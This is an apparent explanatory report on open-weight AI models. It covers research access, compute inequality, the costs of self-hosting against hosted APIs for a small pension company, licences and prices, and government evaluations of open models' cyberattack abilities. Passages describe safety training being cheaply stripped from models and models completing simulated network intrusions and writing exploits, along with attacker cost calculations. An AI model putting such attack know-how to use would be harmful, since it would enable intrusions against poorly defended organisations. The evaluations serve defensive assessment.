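Some researchers who choose open models presumably don't need the weights and could do the same work through a cheap API. About 60% of the open-model choices in Dunivin's single-family papers were Chinese models, mostly Qwen. Researchers at Chinese institutions were much more likely than others to choose Chinese open models, but no more likely to choose other open ones. Dunivin concludes that price, performance, language and local habit probably matter more than any commitment to openness. The country estimates are uncertain because most of the 2026 Qwen papers lacked usable information about where their authors worked.

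Most academic work also uses fairly small models. The median open model in Dong and colleagues' papers had 8 billion weights. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) covers AI models of every kind, including those that analyse images. It found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Nearly three-quarters of those adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion weights, and in every field the typical model was at least three years old when the paper appeared.

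A limit that stopped only the largest new releases would therefore not affect most current research, and nobody could take away the models that laboratories have already downloaded. But it would restrict research more over time, because researchers move to newer models when these are better. Qwen's share of single-family papers reached 22.0% in 2026, while Llama's fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year. Groups that study the strongest open models would be affected first. A limit based on ability would eventually cover small models too, because they keep improving.

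### Who has the computers?

Even without a limit, many universities cannot make much use of those models. Dong and colleagues measured how evenly use is spread among institutions with the Gini index, which is 0 when all have an equal share and approaches 1 when one has everything. In 2026 the index was 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open ones, and 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion weights. All types of language model had started near 1, so the largest open models have spread the least.

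Dong and colleagues also found that research in richer countries is more likely to use open weights. In 2025, a ten-percentage-point higher share of papers using open models was associated with about 32% higher GDP per person. The link with wealth was weakest for closed models, perhaps because researchers can use an API from an ordinary laptop. Of the 20 countries and regions that publish most in the field, Brazil had the lowest share of papers using open models, at 23%. These findings cast doubt on the argument that open weights equalise research, since a poor university that avoids the cost of training a model may still lack the computer needed to run it.

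Trišović and colleagues think cost and technical difficulty plausibly explain why scientists stick to small models. They also found that a paper using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times as many citations on average. Larger models might lead to better science, or well-funded groups might be able to afford large models and also attract attention.

Shared facilities can help researchers whose universities lack the hardware to run open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States, backed by the National Science Foundation, and its European counterpart let researchers read the activations of widely used open models without running the models themselves. But these facilities depend on developers continuing to publish weights.

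### Access programmes for closed models

The main closed suppliers offer researchers free or cheap use of their models, but generally not the kind of access described above. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says that researchers working on AI safety topics the company considers important can apply for credits, normally worth $1,000. The programme covers only standard models and excludes fine-tuning. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and does not explain rejections.

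OpenAI also offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year, and particularly encourages applications from those with little money or institutional support. Its listed interests include how models work "mechanistically", but the credits cover only its public models and would not let a researcher read activations.

A larger OpenAI programme will give 100,000 academics a year of free access roughly equivalent to its $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each academic can invite four collaborators. Axios notes that the offer is aimed at science and mathematics in general and does not meet AI researchers' request for weights and training data. It may still be more useful than downloadable weights to a chemist who wants help with a calculation.

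Researchers who win an award may still have to wait before they can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes, including the publicly run NAIRR pilot, which allocates computing to US researchers. Nine stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Six did not say how long access would last. Lavinda had won a 25-seat research workspace, but the university required a review of even free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, the only response was an automated ticket. One case cannot show how common such delays are, and a downloaded model might well have needed the same review.

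Developers could offer deeper access without publishing weights. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed an interface that would give each researcher only the access their project requires. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how outsiders could study activations and fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or could work on the developer's premises. The security risk is that someone might use such access to reconstruct part of the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators today can only send requests and read the answers.

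### Permission to test

Researchers who test safeguards face another problem because their requests look like misuse. Anthropic does not exempt members of its access programme from its usage policy and may act against their accounts. As alternatives, it offers a programme that pays people to find flaws and an internal approval process for researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee. The approval process is of little help to a small university group without such contacts. OpenAI also applies its ordinary policies to researchers and tells them to appeal if it suspends them by mistake.

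Suppliers also filter requests to prevent chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and Dong and colleagues note that these filters can stop legitimate scientists in those fields. They mention a proposal for a legal "safe harbour" to protect researchers who test models in good faith. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that governments had done little to require access. The EU's AI Act required developers to test their models but set no minimum conditions for outsiders, and British and American proposals were voluntary. A researcher who downloads a model has no account that a supplier could suspend, although the licence and the law still apply.

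### Does openness help to build safeguards?

In Microsoft's copy of the July letter, the signatories claim that open weights let a broad community "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". The research on activations supports the first two parts of this claim. Lu and colleagues developed a way to keep a model in its intended role, and other researchers used the same open model to show that the method's English settings fail in other languages. Without the weights, those researchers would have had to rely on Lu and colleagues' account or ask a supplier for special access.

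Researchers have also used open weights to show how fragile existing safeguards are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several studies in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of open models. In another study, researchers did the same to a closed model through its supplier's fine-tuning service. The weakness therefore lies in the training methods that open and closed developers share. Closed suppliers benefit from knowing about it because they can respond by restricting fine-tuning or adding filters.

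The letter's claim is weakest on improvement over time. Its signatories compare open models with open-source software, where a programmer who finds a flaw can often repair it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model's safety training may be unable to repair it permanently. Lu and colleagues' floor works only while the person running the model keeps it switched on, so it protects a company's customers but does not stop an attacker with a private copy. A closed supplier could apply the same floor to every user, so some safeguards that researchers discover with open weights are more effective on closed models.

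Honest users of open models do benefit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that when well-meaning fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, standard tests often miss the change. A simple check of activations, like the one that worked on small models, might alert the pension company before customers see the replies. But someone would first have to turn the research into a tool that an office without an engineer can use.

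## What does it cost a small organisation to run an open-weight model?

Open weights are usually free, but users still pay for the computers that run them. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and runaway spending has led many companies to consider cheaper open models. Whether an open model saves a small organisation money depends mostly on the model's size and how many hours a day the organisation can keep it in use.

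### How much memory a model needs

A model runs at a useful speed only when its weights fit in the memory of one chip or several linked ones. The memory it needs is the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes per weight. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes. Rounding it to 8 or 4 bits cuts that to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy.

Amazon published its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights, so it should need about 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, 1.1 at 8 bits and 0.55 at 4 bits. TrustList's *Ergo* gives the download sizes as 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes. The rounded 8-bit and 4-bit versions are somewhat larger than calculated because they also contain scaling factors for converting the rounded weights back into usable numbers, and because developers often leave some parts of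 a model unrounded.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger. The company's documentation, *Kimi K3*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, each stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, for a total of 1.4 terabytes. A chip that was standard in data centres a few years ago has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 would take at least 18 of them. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, which raises the minimum to 20. Processing text takes additional memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

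Newer chips have more memory. Dell's catalogue entry for K3 lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, so eight of them can hold the whole model. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version of K3 with most of its weights rounded to 2.5 bits, and it fits on eight older H200 chips. Such coarse rounding can make answers worse, so anyone using this version should test it first. Either option requires a data-centre server, which is far beyond the reach of a ten-person office.

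K3 and Ergo use only a small part of the network for each token, 104 billion weights in K3 and 55 billion in Ergo. This design, called a "mixture of experts", cuts the arithmetic by about 95% compared with using every weight. It does not cut memory in the same way, because the next token may need a different part of the network, so every weight has to be available.

The hardware for a small model is much easier to buy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). At 16 bits it takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. At 4 bits it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for working memory on a good desktop graphics card. Models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fall between these extremes. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts it in the class with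 the best balance of performance and price for local use. At 4 bits, its roughly 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on one data-centre chip.

### Why idle hardware is expensive

A rented server costs the same when nobody is using it, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens share each hour's rent:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ millions of tokens processed per hour

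Suppose eight chips cost $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour in total. A million tokens then cost $1 if the chips process 24 million tokens an hour, and $10 if they process 2.4 million.

Hosting companies have two advantages over a small organisation that runs its own server. Their customers work in different time zones, so the companies' servers are busy for more of the day. They can also process many requests together. Much of the time needed to produce a token is spent reading the necessary weights from memory, and one reading can serve many customers at once. An office that sends one request at a time leaves most of its server's capacity unused even while the server is working.

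Eight chips at a combined $24 an hour cost about $17,500 for a month of 730 hours. If hosted inference costs $1 per million tokens, self-hosting saves money only above about 17.5 billion tokens a month.

Ergo's actual prices change the break-even point slightly. Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. A customer who sends three input tokens for every output token pays an average of $1.50 per million, so renting chips breaks even at 11.7 billion tokens a month. This calculation uses eight Nvidia B200 chips, the minimum for running Ergo according to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026). It also assumes that each chip rents for $3 an hour, and at $6 the break-even would double.

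Discounts for repeated text can push the break-even higher. An AI agent works through a task in many steps and often resends the same documents at each one. Bedrock charges $0.03 per million tokens for input it has recently processed. If nine-tenths of the input qualifies, the average price falls to about $0.85 and the break-even rises to nearly 21 billion tokens.

To process 11.7 billion tokens in a month, a server would have to handle about 4,400 every second, day and night. If all the work arrived during office hours, it would need to handle about 18,400 a second. A startup with 10,000 customers could reach that total if each customer put just over 100 long documents a month through its product.

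### The pension company's monthly bill

Suppose the pension company handles 200 claims letters every working day. Each letter requires 10,000 tokens of documents as input and a 1,000-token draft as output. Over 22 working days, that makes 44 million input tokens and 4.4 million output tokens. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for this as output. The last column of the table adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning per letter.

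| Model | Weights | Input / output price per million tokens | Monthly bill | Monthly bill with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 / $20 | $264 | $704 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2 / $10 | $132 | $352 |
| Ergo | open | $1 / $3 | $57 | $123 |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | closed | $0.07 / $0.35 | $5 | $12 |

The Kimi and Claude prices come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the price of Muse Ember 1.1, Meta's cheapest model, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

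All these bills are tiny compared with the $17,500 it would cost to rent a server for Ergo. At this volume, the company could choose a model on quality, privacy and reliability, with little regard for price.

A smaller organisation can afford to host a small model itself, but doing so still does not save money. One rented chip at $3 an hour costs $2,190 a month, or $528 if the company can switch it off outside office hours. A chip rented for the whole month would have to process 15.6 billion tokens, or about 6,000 a second, to beat Muse Ember 1.1 on price, assuming the same mix of three input tokens to one output token as before. Buying would suit the company better. If a workstation that can run Qwen3.8-27B costs $5,000 and lasts three years, it works out at $139 a month before electricity. A company that wants medical certificates to stay in the building might think that a fair price, but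 it should first test the model on some of its old claims to see whether the drafts are good enough.

### The costs that price lists leave out

Someone has to keep the workstation or server running, and that person may cost more than the hardware. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year and spends one day a week on the model, that time costs $2,500 a month, which is more than renting a single chip. The pension company has no engineer, so it would need a contractor who can come quickly when the machine fails. With only one machine, it would also need a way to work without the model until the machine is fixed.

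*Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, lists the engineer's tasks, which include connecting the model to other software, controlling access, monitoring use, fixing security flaws and filtering inappropriate content. The organisation must also meet privacy and breach-notification rules without the help that a supplier's contract might provide. Fine-tuning may bring further legal duties.

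New models can be harder to run at first because existing software takes time to support them. When Ergo came out, the widely used program vLLM could run it only in a preview version, and llama.cpp, a popular choice for ordinary computers, could not run it at all, according to Cornelißen. Amazon had optimised the model for its own chips, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) said it was unclear how easily customers could run it themselves at first.

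Users also need to check where a model came from. Within a day of Ergo's release, people were sharing copies on Hugging Face with the safeguards removed. An organisation can download the model from the developer's own page and compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer gives. A match shows that the file is the same as the developer's version, but not that the model is safe or accurate.

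The organisation has to test the model. *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* (Govrin, 2026) recommends testing for accuracy, refusals, security weaknesses and political bias, and continuing to monitor the model once it is in use. Govrin runs an AI company and writes about national control of AI, so he has some interest in presenting imported models as risky, but the tests are sensible. Organisations that use hosted inference need them too. Govrin cites a case in which the behaviour of the same version of Z.ai's GLM model differed by 15 points between two hosts because they had put different filters around it.

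Finally, a company that runs its own model may have to bear the whole loss if something goes wrong. Suppliers of hosted AI services often promise to cover certain legal claims, such as copyright claims over the model's output. Cooley warns that self-hosted models may come with no such promise, whether the output infringes copyright or is harmful or wrong. A small organisation could set money aside or buy insurance, and its staff would need to check the model's work. In any case, the pension company should have someone read every letter before it goes out.

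### What the licences allow

The licence determines what users may do with the weights. Many developers write their own licences, some of which limit commercial use or forbid customers to train a competing model on the outputs. Qwen3.8-27B comes with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. With Kimi K2 in July 2025, it asked only that very large businesses display the model's name in their products. Under K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Ergo's licence has a similar rule with the same threshold, which applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, not just its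 income from Ergo.

Neither revenue rule applies to a small organisation that uses the model in its own work, but the organisation may still pay indirectly through its host's prices. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot is seeking a share of revenue from large American cloud companies, and that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines. A host that pays Moonshot has less room to cut its prices. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) offers the later K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10 per million tokens, the same as Moonshot charges. Ergo had nine hosts by 3 December, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), but the cheapest was only 10% below Amazon. Having several hosts protects customers if one cuts them off, but in these two cases it has not yet given them much of a discount.

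Some conditions apply to small users. Cornelißen reports that Amazon requires human supervision, testing and notices to end users when a customer uses Ergo for consequential decisions in medicine, credit, employment or law. A decision on a pension claim that depends on a medical certificate might well count. Amazon also says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk.

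Two practical limits might rule Ergo out for the pension company anyway. The model reads only text, so the company would need other software to convert scanned certificates. And if the company is in Europe, Bedrock may send its requests to data centres anywhere in the world, because Amazon does not yet offer EU-only processing for Ergo.

### Do low prices depend on open weights?

The July signatories argued that open weights lower prices. Meta's Muse Ember is a good test of this claim because it is closed and very cheap. Meta launched it on 9 November at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Version 1.1 replaced it four weeks later and cut both prices by 30%.

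Token prices can mislead, because some models need far more tokens than others for the same task. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, therefore also measures the cost per task in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Muse Ember's cost at $0.14 per task. Two open-weight models built for low cost scored lower and cost more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 at $0.60 per task, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 28 at $0.58. Version 1.1 of Muse Ember scored 41 at $0.08 per task. Meta's cheapest closed model is now ahead of Amazon's open model, Ergo, which scored 38 and costs about ten times as much per token.

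So a small organisation can get very cheap AI without open weights, but Meta might not have priced Muse Ember so low if open models did not exist. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) compares it with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both closed, and all three had the same basic token prices at the time. That looks like competition among closed suppliers. But OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by 80% on 30 July, according to the software company Akka, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights. The timing fits the signatories' argument, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. We cannot tell how much of the low price is due to open weights without knowing what the suppliers were reacting to.

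Muse Ember is available only from Meta, which can raise the price or withdraw the model. Its prices triple for requests above 200,000 tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Version 1.1 answered 25% of questions correctly in a test of factual knowledge, the lowest score among models of similar ability. That matters less for the pension company, because the facts its model needs are in the documents.

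Open-weight models compare better with closed ones among stronger models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has scored 47 on the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its cost in October as $2.11 per task. Meta's larger closed model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 at $6.95 per task. In October, Kimi also came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time, at half its price per token. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol had the same token prices as Kimi. There are cheap and expensive models in both categories, so whether the weights are open is a poor guide to price.

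### Cheaper per attempt, or cheaper per finished job?

The best closed models can be worth their higher prices because a failed job also costs money. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses. Ergo completed 65.4% at an average of $1.41 per attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Claude, which implies about $14 per attempt for Claude.

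A company that uses Ergo therefore saves nearly $13 per attempt, but about 20 more tasks in every hundred fail. The saving disappears if each failure costs more than about $64 to fix, which is perhaps an hour of a programmer's time. The gap was much wider on Amazon's test of very long tasks, where Ergo completed 20.5%, compared with 60.1% for Opus 5.5 and 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Results differ for office work. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Amazon reported scores of 86.2 for Ergo, 89.0 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 90.8 for Opus 5.5. Amazon ran these tests itself and has a product to sell, although it published results in which its model lost. The best closed models may add very little for work like the pension company's letters, but a software firm that gives an agent a whole day's work has much more reason to pay for them.

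### Why buyers still chose closed models in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), the largest study of the choice between open and closed models, combined usage and prices from OpenRouter with scores from public tests. On average, closed models cost six times as much as open ones, yet processed 80% of the tokens each month and earned more than 95% of the revenue. New closed models scored only about 10% higher than open ones, which usually caught up within three to six months.

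Nagle and Yue then looked for closed models for which an open model scored higher and cost less, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Across the whole 2025 market, the saving came to $24.8 billion, with other estimates between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

The large total assumes that OpenRouter's customers, who account for just under 1% of the market, are typical. It also assumes that the test scores capture everything a buyer cares about, and Nagle and Yue say they do not. They suggest that buyers may have stayed with closed models because switching is costly, because they trusted a familiar brand or because they did not want a foreign model, but their data could not separate these reasons. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many businesses want to switch, but open models are too weak on tasks unlike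 those in their training. If that is right, some of the estimated saving would have gone on correcting mistakes.

Small organisations have their own good reasons to keep using their current models. The pension company spends so little on tokens that even a 90% discount would not pay for a week of testing a new model. A startup that spends $50,000 a month has much more to gain, and some startups have evidently switched. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models have since reached 69.1% of the tokens in a comparison of open and closed models on OpenRouter. Many OpenRouter users have overcome whatever held buyers back in 2025. Buyers also can't assume that the typical sixfold price difference applies to the best models of late 2026, since Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same price as one of OpenAI's models.

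### Who gains from downloading, and who from a host?

Downloading a large model makes financial sense for an organisation that processes billions of tokens a month at a fairly steady rate and already employs people who can run servers. A few successful startups fit that description, but most small organisations do not. A university with its own computing cluster may also benefit, because it has already paid for the chips and staff, so running a model overnight costs little more than the electricity. Some users will accept a loss to keep their data. Gupta (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses are willing to pay more to run Ergo themselves for this reason.

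Many more organisations could sensibly download a small model. A clinic or law office with confidential files and a simple, repetitive task might do well to run one on a workstation with a contractor's help. It would pay extra to keep its files private and to have a model that nobody can withdraw.

Hosted inference suits organisations that want a strong open model but don't have enough work to keep a server busy. They can switch hosts if one raises its prices, and some hosts will fine-tune a model for them, as Together AI does with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most small users get the largest open models through hosts, so rules for hosts could affect them almost as much as rules on releasing models.

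Many small businesses need neither. If a closed model does the job for $5 a month, or comes with office software they already have, an open one would add work without saving a noticeable amount of money. The pension company is close to this group. Its best choice is probably an API, open or closed, from a supplier whose contract allows the company to send it medical documents. If its customers or regulator will not accept that, it should buy the workstation and budget mainly for the person who looks after it.

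## How good are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

The pension company can draft letters with an open-weight model for a few dollars a month, and an attacker trying to break into its computers pays the same prices. In government tests during 2026, the best open-weight models sometimes completed entire attacks on small simulated company networks without human help. They were about four to seven months behind the best closed models.

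### Short tasks and long attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI chose Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks when it was released.

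One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a software flaw, attacking a website, breaking encryption or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 needed one to three years in security, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

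At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When AISI repeated the 2026 comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. In similar internal tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

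The other part tested the models on long attacks against several simulated networks. AISI gave detailed results for one of them, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

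On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cyberattacks even when new. AISI's headline gap of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, while V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones. AISI's results on its other simulated networks were broadly similar.

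### Why the long attacks showed a larger gap

A small difference in reliability matters more over many steps. If one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, they would look almost the same on a single short task. But if the steps were independent and the models had only one try at each, the first would complete a 32-step task in 52% of runs and the second in 19%.

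GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

The way AISI measures the gap may also exaggerate the difference between the two tests. AISI matches an open model to a closed model with similar results and counts the months between their releases. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so an open model that falls slightly short of Opus 4.6 may be matched to Opus 4.5 instead, which adds about three months to its gap. AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

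### What an attack costs

A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimated the same run at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

These figures compare equal amounts of text, and V4-Pro made less progress for its $1.19. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28.

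All the figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so its actual costs may have been different, and an attacker's costs may be too.

An attacker can ignore failures and needs to succeed only once, so cheap attempts are valuable. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, then over n runs:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

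One run of Opus costs $85, which would pay for 71 runs of V4-Pro. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 71. But if a model cannot perform one of the necessary steps at all, its chance of success is zero and more runs waste money.

On a real network, repeated failures might also set off an alarm. An attacker can avoid that by trying 71 different companies once each. This makes cheap models a particular worry for small organisations, which a criminal may not have thought worth 20 hours of an expert's time.

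Low token prices also make longer attempts affordable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study in which Lyptus Research measured how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers raised the model's token limit from two million to ten million.

When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that hacking ability was becoming much cheaper and easier to obtain. However, advertised token prices are for hosted inference, and an attacker who doesn't want a host watching has to pay for private hardware. At $24 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for eight rented chips, two hours would cost about as much as the GLM-5.2 run. A criminal group could still afford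 that, and could keep the server busy by attacking several targets at once.

### Later models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

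They also used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains it and the patch that fixes it. The model then has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The score reflects how far each exploit gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

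The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain this weakness. That is plausible because those answers would contain few examples of exploit writing if the other model's supplier blocks it, but the test alone cannot confirm it.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On this evidence, open models are closer to the lead in finding flaws than in exploiting them.

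Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

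Irregular had seen much less from earlier models. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved nothing in a suite of long attacks. Kimi K3 was much more reliable on that suite but produced no verified solution on a harder set. By late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Firefox, another browser, at about $1,000 each.

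AISI tested K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than before, and published the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three runs out of ten, against two for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few runs, the results show only that the two models are similar, not that Kimi is the better attacker. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42.

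Neither model broke into the hardest network, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had already done so. So in December, anyone could download a model roughly as good at cyberattacks as the best closed model had been in June.

### How far behind are open models?

In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly larger gap than AISI had in July. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses Epoch's Cyber ECI, a version of its capability index that measures cyber skills. The table also includes Lyptus Research's estimate, which covers 291 tasks.

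| Source | Open model | Test | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | open models generally | 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | three new networks | about 4–5 |

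The last figure is the time from the release of Mythos 5 in June to either Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in October or its publication of the weights in November. AISI itself concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July.

These estimates are close, considering how different the methods were. AISI matches an open model to the closed model it most resembles on AISI's own tests, while Epoch places models on a common scale. AISI and Epoch also examined different models, three months apart.

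A sudden advance in closed models could explain some of the remaining difference. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes on one task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

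In July, AISI matched both of its open models with closed ones from before this jump, so its result could not show how long open developers would need to make the same jump. Until they did, the nearest match for even an improving open model could still be a closed model from February, and the measured gap would grow every month. GLM-5.3 may have been in that position, since six to seven months before its August announcement is January or February, before the jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro then matched a closed model from after the jump, and the gap on AISI's tests was small again.

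Lyptus also found that the length of the attack tasks the best models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can.

The gap for the next release could be shorter or longer than average, because a Chinese developer might make a jump of its own or decide not to publish its strongest model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's closed models in 2027, according to Martin. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but few small organisations will get much done in four months.

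### Do safeguards make a difference?

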